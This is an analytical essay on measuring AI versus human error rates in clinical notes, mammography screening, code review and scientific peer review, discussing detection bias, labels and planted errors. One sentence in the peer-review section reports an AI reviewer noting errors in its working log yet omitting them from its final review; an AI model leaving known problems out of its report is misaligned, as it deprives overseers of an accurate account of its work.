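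A hallucination rate of 20% seems high for physicians who could replay the recording. Fox and colleagues argue that it reflects the standard as much as the notes. But an overly harsh standard, applied equally, would normally make the scribe and the physicians look more alike. If the reviewers wrongly flagged 10% of the clean notes from each and caught the same share of real hallucinations from both, the scribe's true rate would be 2.1 times the physicians' rate, rather than the recorded 1.55 times.

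Length could account for some of the difference. Reviewers found the AI notes much less succinct, and a note with more statements has more chances to contain a false one. If the AI notes contained about 50% more statements than the human ones, the two writers might have been equally reliable per statement. Palm and colleagues do not report lengths. The rate per note is probably still more useful to a doctor who relies on the whole note.

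A larger set of AI products did worse. *Rapid evaluation of artificial intelligence technology used for ambient dictation in primary care* (Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven AI scribes with people on five simulated primary care visits. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes the 18 human note-takers as physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Both groups worked from audio recordings. Thirty blinded raters took part, and NEJM Clinician reports that six of them scored each note.

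Human notes scored higher than AI notes in all five cases and in all ten areas assessed. The gap was widest for a back pain visit, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to HealthDay (2026). Across all the cases, the AI notes scored 1.23 points lower for thoroughness on a five-point scale. Awesome Capital (2026) reports a difference of 0.9 points for freedom from hallucination.

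The study was part of a "technology sprint" sponsored by the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), according to Federal Practitioner, and two authors disclosed that they worked for its parent department. The VHA runs hospitals and might buy a scribe, but it doesn't sell one, so it had less at stake in the result than Suki. The researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting results for individual vendors. This is a serious limitation for a hospital, which will buy one product rather than the average of eleven. The best product may have come close to the human notes.

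Both studies scored notes with versions of the same questionnaire, which can be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two people rated each of 220 emergency department notes, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.07. Ratings that noisy make it hard to judge a single note, but they are much less likely to produce a deficit in every case and every area when six blinded raters score each note.

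Thoroughness was the scribe's main strength in Palm and colleagues' study but the scribes' greatest weakness in Reddy's. Sound quality may partly explain the difference. Palm and colleagues excluded very poor recordings, whereas Reddy's team deliberately included background noise in one visit and face masks in another, and the gaps were wider in those visits. Reddy's team also averaged results across products that may have been much worse than Suki's.

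People in both studies could concentrate on a recording with no patient waiting, which probably made their notes better than ordinary ones. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* instead compared AI notes with notes clinicians had written for the same appointments during their normal work. The AI notes scored higher overall but slightly lower for accuracy. There were only 18 pairs of notes, and their accuracy scores differed by a total of three rating points.

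| Study | Human notes | Overall score, AI against people | Accuracy or invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues | Written from recordings of 97 real visits | 4.20 against 4.25 out of 5 | Hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of human notes |
| Reddy and colleagues | Written from recordings of 5 simulated visits | AI lower in every case | AI 0.9 points lower for freedom from hallucination |
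| *Performance, acceptability, and impact* | Written in normal practice, 18 visits | 37.06 against 34.6 out of 40 | AI 0.17 points lower for accuracy |

AI was less accurate than humans in all three comparisons. The first two used blinded reviewers, so they are strong evidence that the gap isn't just a result of people checking AI more closely. How far this applies to current products is less clear, because Suki's notes date from October 2024, and Palm and colleagues called them somewhat outdated a year later.

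Applying the same check to notes from a working clinic could be unfair to doctors. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes from the US veterans' health system with transcripts of the visits. The notes omitted most of the issues that patients raised, and nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that were not in the transcript. Some of these additions may have been wrong, but others may have been correct, because a doctor can see a swollen ankle or read an old test result without mentioning it aloud. A reviewer who has only the transcript might record a correct observation as a fabrication. An AI scribe that works from the audio alone would not be wrongly marked down in this way, because it has no such observations to add.

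None of these comparisons covers the final note in the patient's record. A doctor is supposed to correct the scribe's draft before signing it. Taylor Anderson, a doctor who led an earlier study of scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there was no research on the edited notes. The studies are therefore a better guide to how carefully doctors need to check the drafts than to how many errors would remain if a clinic adopted a scribe.

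### Cancers that appear between screenings

Cancer screening provides a check that depends much less on a reviewer's judgement. When a radiologist sees something suspicious on a mammogram, the woman comes back for tests, which show whether the radiologist was right. If the radiologist sees nothing, nobody looks for a mistake, but any tumour the woman has may grow until she notices a lump or other symptoms and a doctor diagnoses it. A cancer diagnosed this way before the next scheduled screening is called an *interval cancer*.

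Interval cancers therefore reveal misses that nobody knew about at the time. They do so in much the same way whether or not the radiologist used AI, because a tumour's growth doesn't depend on who or what examined the mammogram. Some interval cancers aren't misses, because the tumour appeared or became visible only after the screening. But if women are assigned to the two methods at random, each group should have about the same number of these tumours, so a difference in interval cancers should reflect a difference in misses.

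*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of this kind with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared radiologists with and without AI, and did not test AI alone. Swedish cancer charities and public bodies funded it.

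ecancer gives the numbers of cancers behind the published rates:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last row is the *sensitivity* of each method. The difference between 80.5% and 73.8% is statistically significant (p = 0.031). In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (the specificity), so the gain in sensitivity did not come from calling more healthy women back.

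The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. With AI, there were also fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), but these counts include some of the same cancers, so they are not independent confirmation.

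The 12% may understate the reduction in misses. If, for illustration, 45 of the interval cancers in each group had been impossible to see at screening, the radiologists would have missed 37 with AI and 48 without it, a reduction of 23%. Because the counts are small, that figure would be as uncertain as the 12%.

One weakness of sensitivity as a measure is that it rises when screening finds tumours that would not have caused symptoms during follow-up. Finding these tumours does not change the number of interval cancers. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, the AI group had 420 recorded cancers and the control group had 355, although randomisation should have produced groups with similar numbers of tumours. Chance may explain some of the gap of 65, but most of it probably consists of tumours that radiologists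 found with AI, while similar tumours in the control group went unrecorded because they had caused no symptoms by the end of the follow-up.

Unnoticed tumours of this kind are missing from the control group's record, which makes the group's sensitivity look higher than it was. If the control group really had 420 cancers too, its radiologists found 62% of them rather than 74%. But some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Sensitivity counts every tumour found as a success, harmful or not. The rate of interval cancers falls only when earlier detection prevents a cancer from appearing later, so it is the better measure of misses that matter, though its result here is less certain.

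Even interval cancers include only the misses that are diagnosed before the next scheduled screening. In-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, seldom cause symptoms, so those a radiologist misses will rarely appear as interval cancers. The measured sensitivity for in-situ cancers will therefore be too high in both groups. This may be why Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones.

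A separate study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), compared AI alone with the first human reader on the same mammograms, using about 116,000 cases from five screening services. The AI system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the human reader. It would also have recalled more women for tests (6.5% against 5.5%).

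Comparisons that reuse old mammograms can be biased against the AI system, because the human readers decided which women had further tests. If only the AI system would have recalled a woman, she probably had no biopsy at the time. Even if she had a tumour, the recall would look like a false alarm unless the tumour was found later. The Swedish trial avoided this problem because radiologists acted on their AI-supported readings at the time.

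### Who reviews AI-written code

Software teams usually review a change before they merge it into the shared code. The evidence is mixed on whether they check AI-written changes more closely. Studies of coding projects have found that AI-written code goes through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, but that 61% of changes written by AI agents have no recorded review. Both can be true if the first figure covers only changes that somebody reviewed.

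The developer who gave the agent its task may have checked a change even if no review was recorded. But a count of the faults that reviewers wrote down would cover some AI-written changes very thoroughly and most not at all.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm that inspected AI and human work more evenly. Management had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of new changes as AI-written. They compared changes by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size. After the target was announced, AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. But they did not go through more rounds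 of review, and they were just as likely to get a human review.

The number of code changes tripled over the period, while the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The share of all changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. If the company had compared the faults its human reviewers found in 2024 and 2026, the later code could easily have looked cleaner because people reviewed a smaller share of it.

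### Tracing bugs back from their fixes

Researchers can avoid relying on reviewers' comments by looking for bugs that surface after a change is merged. They usually start from a later change that fixed a bug, identify the lines it altered, and use the project's version history to find the earlier change that last modified those lines. That earlier change counts as *bug-inducing*.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged changes by AI agents with 2,275 by people in popular open-source Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

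This result describes code that people had already accepted. Across the projects, developers had merged 77% of the agents' proposed changes and rejected the rest. The merge rate ranged from 38% for Devin to 90% for OpenAI's Codex. Reviewers presumably rejected some of the worst work, so the result measures agents and reviewers together. It is useful only to teams that will keep reviewing their agents' code.

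The agents also did a different mix of work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers used them mainly for repetitive, well-structured tasks, which probably carry a lower risk of bugs. Some of the "human" changes may also have involved AI, which would make the two groups look more alike. Like the Georgia Tech team, the researchers relied on the signatures that agents leave, so code a developer copied from a chatbot would count as human.

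Many of the agents' changes were also recent. Codex wrote three quarters of the merged agent changes that the researchers could sample from. It came out in May 2025, and data collection ended that November, so developers had at most about six months to find and fix bugs in its code. If the human changes in the sample were older on average, their bugs had more time to surface.

### Follow-up fixes and a placebo

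He and colleagues instead asked whether a developer who had merged an AI-labelled change was especially likely to propose a bug fix in the same code repository soon afterwards. Counting such fixes alone would be misleading, because developers who use AI heavily submit more changes of every kind. They would submit more bug fixes even if their earlier code had contained no bugs.

The researchers therefore used new features as a placebo, a comparison outcome that bugs in the earlier change should not increase. If AI-written changes caused unusually many bugs, follow-up fixes should rise by more than follow-up features, whereas both should rise together if the developers were just busy. The difference between the two was 0.3 percentage points over seven days (p = 0.78) and 0.6 points over fourteen days (p = 0.63), neither of which is distinguishable from zero.

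He and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because they could match a fix to a repository but not to particular files. A fix might concern an old bug in a different part of the program. The method also misses bugs that a colleague fixes and bugs that take more than two weeks to appear. New features are also an imperfect placebo, because a developer who spends the week repairing faulty code has less time to build anything new. But that would tend to exaggerate the difference, so it can't explain why they found so little difference.

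Other figures from the same company are less reassuring. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features and 1.8-fold for changes overall. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or may have been repairing what AI had recently broken. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no data from the company's issue tracker.

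The share of changes that undid earlier ones, called reverts, fell slightly across the company. This is weak evidence of quality because the share can also fall when the total number of changes grows. AI-labelled changes were less likely than others to be reverts, but that only shows which tasks developers gave to AI, not how often they had to undo AI-written code.

### Bugs that nobody has fixed

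Both methods start from a fix, so neither can detect a bug that nobody has tried to repair. If developers find and fix a smaller share of the agents' bugs than of the human ones, the agents can seem just as reliable while introducing more bugs. The placebo corrects for how busy developers are, but not for bugs they haven't noticed.

Developers may find a smaller share of the bugs in AI-written code when fewer people read it before it is merged, because fewer people then know it well enough to notice odd behaviour. But reviewers left slightly more comments on AI-labelled changes at He and colleagues' company, and developers who distrust AI may watch its code more closely after merging it. Neither study measured the probability of detecting a bug in either kind of code, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

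Researchers cannot always trace a bug to its origin, even after somebody has fixed it. If a programmer forgot to check a user's password, the fix may only add new lines, leaving no faulty line whose history researchers can look up. Omissions are therefore hard to count in code, as they are in clinical notes, and a group that makes more of them will look better than it should.

Planting errors would avoid much of this difficulty, because the researchers would know how many there are to find. Longer follow-up would help too, but less than it does in cancer screening. A missed tumour will often become apparent later, whereas a security flaw may cause no visible trouble until an attacker finds it.

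## Do people treat the same error differently when told an AI made it?

Most people who check AI work, like the supervisor in the invoice firm, know that an AI system produced it. Comparing the number of errors they find in AI and human work can't show whether this knowledge affects their checking, because the work itself also differs. Researchers therefore give people identical work and change only the label that says who produced it.

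If the work is identical, its true error rate is too, so the true ratio in the formula for recorded error rates is 1 and any difference in recorded errors must come from the checkers. Suppose 200 supervisors each check the same 100 invoices, of which 20 are wrong. Their firm tells half of them, chosen at random, that a clerk entered the invoices, and tells the rest that an AI system did. If the first group records 10 errors on average and the second 12, the AI label alone has raised the recorded error rate by a fifth. Because the firm knows which 20 invoices are wrong, it can also check whether the extra recorded errors are real.

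Labelling work as AI-made might change how closely people check it, whether they correct an error in it, or how harshly they judge the error. Each of these affects the error record differently, so grouping them as "bias against AI" can be misleading. Closer checking makes people more likely to notice an error. Harsher judgement matters later, when someone decides whether the error is bad enough to log. Correction often determines whether the error does any harm, but it may never be logged, for example when a supervisor fixes a wrong amount without reporting it.

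### How closely people look

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. The code came from pre-ChatGPT versions of two open-source projects, so people had written all of it. The researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

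Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to a six-line passage that otherwise took about 15, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made little difference to very short passages. The label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. People usually make short jumps when reading line by line and longer ones when skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that the participants took more time but were no more thorough.

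That conclusion seems too strong. A reader's eyes make jumps of the same length whether they read a passage once or twice, but the second reading may well turn up a fault. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which longer looks at faulty code were associated with finding more bugs. They planted faults in all four of their own files but chose not to measure how many the reviewers found, so it is unknown whether the extra time made reviewers more likely to find them.

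The extra time may have causes besides suspicion of AI. The label also highlighted the passage and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. This checking takes time regardless of how much a reviewer trusts AI.

In interviews afterwards, 20 participants said they had judged all the code by the same criteria, while 12 said they had looked for different things in the AI-labelled passages. One test manager expected AI to get the logic right but write poor-quality code, so concentrated on quality. Participants who trusted AI less concentrated on the logic. A label could therefore change which errors reviewers catch even if the total stays the same, which is another reason to correct each class of error separately.

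Experiments from before the current language models had mixed results. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, found that people reviewed code differently depending on its stated origin. According to Khojah and colleagues, those reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when they believed a machine had written it. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, had 37 computer science students review small code changes inside a brain scanner. Each change came with a picture of a man, a woman or a computer as its author. The students spent an average of 21.7 seconds on changes labelled as a machine's and the same on those labelled as a man's. But each change stayed on the screen for only 25 seconds, so even students who distrusted the machine couldn't have spent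 much longer on its changes.

An experiment that changes only the label on a piece of work deliberately leaves out any real differences between AI and human work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses practitioners' comments to build a theory that scepticism towards AI code leads to deeper and slower reviews, while polished code gets less attention. One practitioner said, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones". These are opinions rather than measurements. If they are right, reviewers could look harder at AI code and still catch a smaller share of its errors, and an experiment with identical code would detect only the extra effort.

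### Whether people correct the error

The best evidence on correction comes from schools. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's answers to an exercise in their own subject, along with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. They told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, chosen at random. For some teachers, the mark was too harsh, because the pupil had got four of the five answers right and deserved 8. For others, it was too lenient, because the pupil had got only one right and deserved 2.

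Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved. Goulas and colleagues measured the gap between this mark and the correct one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

| | Mark too harsh (5 instead of 8) | Mark too lenient (5 instead of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, colleague's mark | 1.384 | 1.930 |
| Average gap, AI's mark | 1.584 | 1.813 |
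| Estimated effect of the AI label, without controls | 0.264 (p = 0.022) | −0.116 (p = 0.663) |
| Estimated effect of the AI label, with controls | 0.300 (p = 0.003) | −0.108 (p = 0.685) |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they believed the marks came from an AI system. Goulas and colleagues' headline figure is that the AI label made the gap 22% larger, which comes from dividing the adjusted estimate of 0.30 by the gap for a colleague's mark. The raw averages differ by only 0.20, or 14%. Even the estimate without controls adjusts for the teachers' subjects and counties, so it is not a plain difference between averages.

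Adjustment is legitimate, and the researchers registered their design in advance. But adjusting usually changes an estimate only a little when labels are randomly assigned, and here it increased the estimated effect by half. The effect is probably real, since both estimates are statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for the adjusted estimate runs from 0.10 to 0.50.

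On average, teachers removed about 1.6 points of the three-point error when told that the harsh mark came from a colleague, and about 1.4 when told that it came from AI. These figures assume that few teachers overshot the correct mark. If a school measured its graders' mistakes by how far teachers changed the marks, an AI system that marked too harshly would seem about 12% more accurate than an equally harsh colleague, or 19% on the adjusted estimate.

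Teachers corrected lenient marks about equally under both labels, but the 95% interval for that comparison (−0.63 to 0.41) includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases in an analysis of both groups together. This contrast is less certain than the result for harsh marks alone, because the separate intervals overlap so much. The direction of the error seems to have mattered more than the label. When the mark came from a colleague, the average gap was 0.55 points larger for lenient marks than for harsh ones, perhaps because teachers dislike lowering a pupil's mark.

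The experiment measures teachers' willingness to overrule a mark already given, not their ability to spot errors. A checklist told them which of the five answers were right, so they could work out the correct mark without judging the pupil's work. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that teachers might defer to AI more, or rely more on their own judgement, in real grading, where the right mark is less obvious and they are tired or short of time. Each teacher also marked only one piece of work, and no real pupil's grade depended on it.

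Goulas and colleagues think the teachers deferred to harsh AI marks mainly because they saw the AI grader as competent, and to a lesser extent because they saw it as responsible for its decisions. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. But teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so some may have been justifying their choice.

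The teachers deferred to AI despite distrusting it. Their average willingness to let AI grade at all was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are less certain than the overall effect. An organisation that picks its most technically confident staff to check an AI system might be picking the people least inclined to overrule it.

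### How harshly people judge it

People generally judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a person, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested whether people do this partly because they dislike whatever is unusual. In two online studies with 1,199 Americans in total, participants read about an organisation testing how well it screened applicants or products. In the first study, an admissions officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 students who had gone on to fail at college. In the second, an audio analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

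The researchers also varied which method was the usual one. They told some participants that the organisation had relied on people for the past ten years, as 85% of similar organisations did, and told others the same about algorithms. Participants then rated how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about continued use of whoever had made it. The table shows the average of the two ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6:

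| Study | Usual method | Person's mistake | Algorithm's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| College admissions | People | 4.23 | 5.01 |
| College admissions | Algorithms | 4.60 | 4.91 |
| Loudspeaker testing | People | 4.68 | 5.36 |
| Loudspeaker testing | Algorithms | 4.93 | 5.16 |

Participants rated the algorithm's mistake 0.7 to 0.8 points worse than the person's when people were the usual method, but only 0.2 to 0.3 points worse when algorithms were. Most of the change came from harsher ratings of people rather than milder ratings of algorithms, particularly in the admissions study. The framing had an even larger effect on whether participants would recommend whoever had made the mistake for future use, and in the loudspeaker study it reversed their preference for people.

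Ratings like these could affect an error log, because many organisations record only errors that somebody considers serious. Suppose the college logged an admissions mistake only if a member of staff rated it about 5 or higher. If staff gave the same ratings as Tariq and colleagues' participants, and the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of staff would log the officer's mistake and about 60% would log the algorithm's. If algorithms were the usual method, the figures would be about 45% and 56%. A bell curve is a crude fit for a scale that stops at 6, but the example shows that a difference of less than one point in severity can make the algorithm's recorded error rate nearly double the officer's.

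Judging the algorithm more harshly may be fair. A college that keeps a poor algorithm may apply the same flaw to every applicant, whereas one poor admissions officer handles only some of them. Participants may have had this in mind, since one of the two ratings asked about continued use. They also learned of the mistakes from a written description, so the studies didn't test whether people would have noticed them.

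### Judging the author and judging the code

The algorithms in those studies worked alone. Software engineers more often use AI as an assistant, and then the person using it may take the blame. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at a large technology company where only 41% of engineers had ever used the company's AI coding tool. In the test, 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code, and those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower.

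The more detailed figures in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) show that the penalty applied to the author and hardly at all to the code. The average competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale. Average ratings of the work's quality were 7.02 and 6.90 under the two labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.265). Reviewers who think less of the author but no less of the code have no obvious reason to record more errors in it, so this penalty need not affect recorded error rates.

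Engineers who had not adopted the AI tool rated authors who used AI 0.90 points lower than those who did not, while engineers who had adopted it showed no significant difference in their ratings. Using AI lowered women's ratings by 0.83 points and men's by 0.41. Gai said in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that the harshest raters were most often senior male engineers who had not adopted AI.

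In a study by Huang and colleagues, students accepted 78.0% of the code changes labelled as a machine's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 84.4% of those labelled as a woman's. Huang and colleagues describe this as a bias against machines of about 4%, but that figure compares the machine label with the two human labels combined, and most of it comes from the higher acceptance rate for changes labelled as a woman's. The acceptance rates for the machine and the man differ by only 1.7 percentage points, which could easily arise by chance with 1,722 decisions divided among three labels.

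The students' comments are a clearer sign of bias. When the researchers asked them to compare the two kinds of change, 23 remarks described the changes attributed to the machine as worse and 8 described them as better, although people had written all the changes. The experiment had no agreed right answer for each change, so it is impossible to tell whether students who rejected a change attributed to the machine had caught a real fault or recorded one that wasn't there.

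A more recent experiment on code review found no penalty for using AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. The description said whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. The researchers also varied the author's job title between the most junior level and principal engineer, a much more senior rank.

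The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments reviewers left. Its estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.06. The penalty that Gai and her colleagues found would be about −0.28 on this scale, so Butler and colleagues can rule out an effect that large among these engineers. Reviewers did, however, rate the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when a junior engineer had supposedly written it, and they rated the junior author 0.18 standard deviations less competent.

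This junior penalty complicates comparisons of human and AI errors, because reviewers also judge people's work differently depending on seniority. If a firm compares its AI system with its most junior staff, reviewers may already be rating the human work too low. But seniority did not affect the number of comments, so a firm might avoid this problem by counting faults instead of asking for ratings.

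Butler and colleagues' result for the AI label has some weaknesses. They did not check whether each participant had noticed the sentence about AI, though reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of the 238 free-text responses about AI-labelled code and in 7 of the 236 about the rest, so at least some had read it. The first question after each review asked for the author's level, which reminded participants of seniority just before they rated the code. Nothing similar reminded them of AI, which may partly explain why only seniority had an effect. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and has an interest in finding that reviewers don't look down on people who use them.

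Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues counted reviewers' comments rather than the bugs they found. An equal number of comments doesn't guarantee equal detection, since a reviewer can comment twice on variable names and miss the bug. In the study by He and colleagues, AI-labelled changes received slightly more comments, but the code itself may have differed.

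### Why the results differ

Familiarity with AI probably explains much of the disagreement over penalties. Butler and colleagues point out that 97.8% of their participants used AI to write code, and that the engineers at Gai's company who had adopted AI imposed no penalty either. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, because engineers who already think well of AI are more likely to adopt it. Tariq and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they randomly chose who would hear that algorithms were the usual method. If familiarity is the cause, people should judge AI errors less harshly as AI becomes routine in their workplaces. But Butler and colleagues also cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI. People who liked technology lost less trust, but they still lost some.

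The studies also differ in the role the label gives to AI. Huang and colleagues presented the machine as the sole author, and Tariq and colleagues' algorithm made its decisions alone. At Microsoft, AI had only helped a named engineer, who remained responsible. Butler and colleagues suggest this may be another reason they found no penalty. A firm that lets AI agents submit code under their own names could therefore see harsher reviews than the Microsoft result suggests.

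The Greek teachers were wary of AI grading but still let its harsh marks stand, so familiarity can't explain why they deferred to it. One difference is that the teachers had to replace a mark with one of their own, whereas the engineers and Tariq and colleagues' participants gave an opinion of somebody's work or mistake. It takes more confidence to overrule a mark than to think poorly of whoever gave it. If that is the reason, the same person could be harsh about AI errors in a survey and too lenient with them at work. An organisation then couldn't use staff attitudes to predict the direction of its detection bias.

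These experiments give no evidence that a label alone distorts recorded error rates as much as the choice of what to check and which standard to apply. Changing the instructions raised the number of verified errors in Fox and colleagues' sample of AI notes more than eightfold, while the AI label changed the average correction of a harsh mark by less than a fifth. An effect of that size can still reverse a close comparison.

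Labels can also affect who is blamed for an error. When an engineer hides the use of AI, any error in the code counts as the engineer's own. Gai and her colleagues asked 919 engineers whether their manager would think less of their coding ability for using AI. Of those who expected hardly any penalty, 61% had adopted the AI tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Gai told HR Reporter that if employers force people to disclose AI use, some will avoid it and others will lie about how much they use it.

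## How well do human and AI reviewers catch errors?

A supervisor who checks invoices can count the errors she finds but not the ones she misses, because a wrong invoice that she approves goes into the records as correct. A careless reviewer can therefore leave the same log as a careful reviewer who had few errors to find. Telling them apart requires planting errors or having someone else check the same invoices.

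Measuring a reviewer requires both the detection probability and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of correct work that the reviewer flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 invoices are wrong. One reviewer catches 40 of them but also flags 95 correct invoices, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Another catches 25 and flags 10 correct invoices, a rate of about 1%. The first reviewer has the higher detection probability (80%, compared with 50%), but 70% of the first reviewer's flags are false, compared with 29% of the second's.

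A reviewer's detection rate is of little use without its false-alarm rate, because a reviewer could catch every error by flagging everything. One automatic method in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, for example, flagged 98.7% of the clinical notes that contained no planted error.

### Why AI reviewers get tested more

Testing AI reviewers with planted errors is cheap. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI set-ups, most of which cost 40 cents or less per paper. Expert time is much scarcer. The 45 scientists who rated human and AI reviews for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* spent 469 hours on 82 papers. Software can also review several copies of the same paper, each with different errors, without remembering the earlier ones, whereas a person would soon realise that it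 was a test.

Tests of AI reviewers have therefore multiplied. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compares its own test with eleven earlier AI review systems and benchmarks. All the studies below that planted errors in scientific papers gave those papers to AI reviewers but not to human reviewers.

A journal editor can look up how many planted errors an AI reviewer missed, but probably has no such figure for any of the journal's human reviewers. An AI reviewer that misses 30% of errors may seem unfit for the job simply because nobody has measured how many errors human reviewers miss.

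### Planted errors in scientific papers

The best AI reviewer in Litvak's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so different systems missed different errors. The systems that caught the most errors generally also made the most comments, but nobody checked whether the other comments were right, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

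*To Err Is Human* used five papers that its own researchers had helped to write. The researchers made three copies of each paper and put six mistakes in each copy, for a total of 90. Their AI checker found 60% of the mistakes. It did best on formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%), though with so few mistakes of each kind the difference could be chance.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The choice of model mattered most. With only a one-sentence request to referee the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. The researchers' own system, which looks up cited papers and recalculates numbers, found 70.6%. Most systems caught a higher share of the blatant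 errors than of the subtle ones.

Zubeldia and colleagues also had every system review unaltered copies of the papers, and estimated that most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%. An unaltered paper can still contain its authors' mistakes, so the researchers used other models and software to check each alleged error before counting it as a false positive.

*ProReviewer* (2026) reports a much lower figure. The best AI reviewer caught only 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. That reviewer ran on a small model. It also left some errors out of its final review after noting them in its working log, much as hospital staff left out some of the harm they had noticed.

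### Old human errors that AI review makes visible

The checker in *To Err Is Human* also scanned 2,500 papers that had passed human review and been published since 2018 at leading AI conferences and in a journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

People confirmed 83.2% of the mistakes that the checker alleged in 60 papers. Those papers were not typical, because the researchers drew them from papers in which the checker had alleged at least one potentially serious mistake. If 83.2% of the allegations were right across all 2,500 papers, and the checker found 60% of real mistakes, there would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.6), most of them minor.

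The checker raised the number of recorded errors from almost none to several per paper. If someone ran it only on new AI-written papers and compared the results with published corrections to older human-written papers, the AI papers would seem far worse even if both sets were equally accurate.

### Omissions

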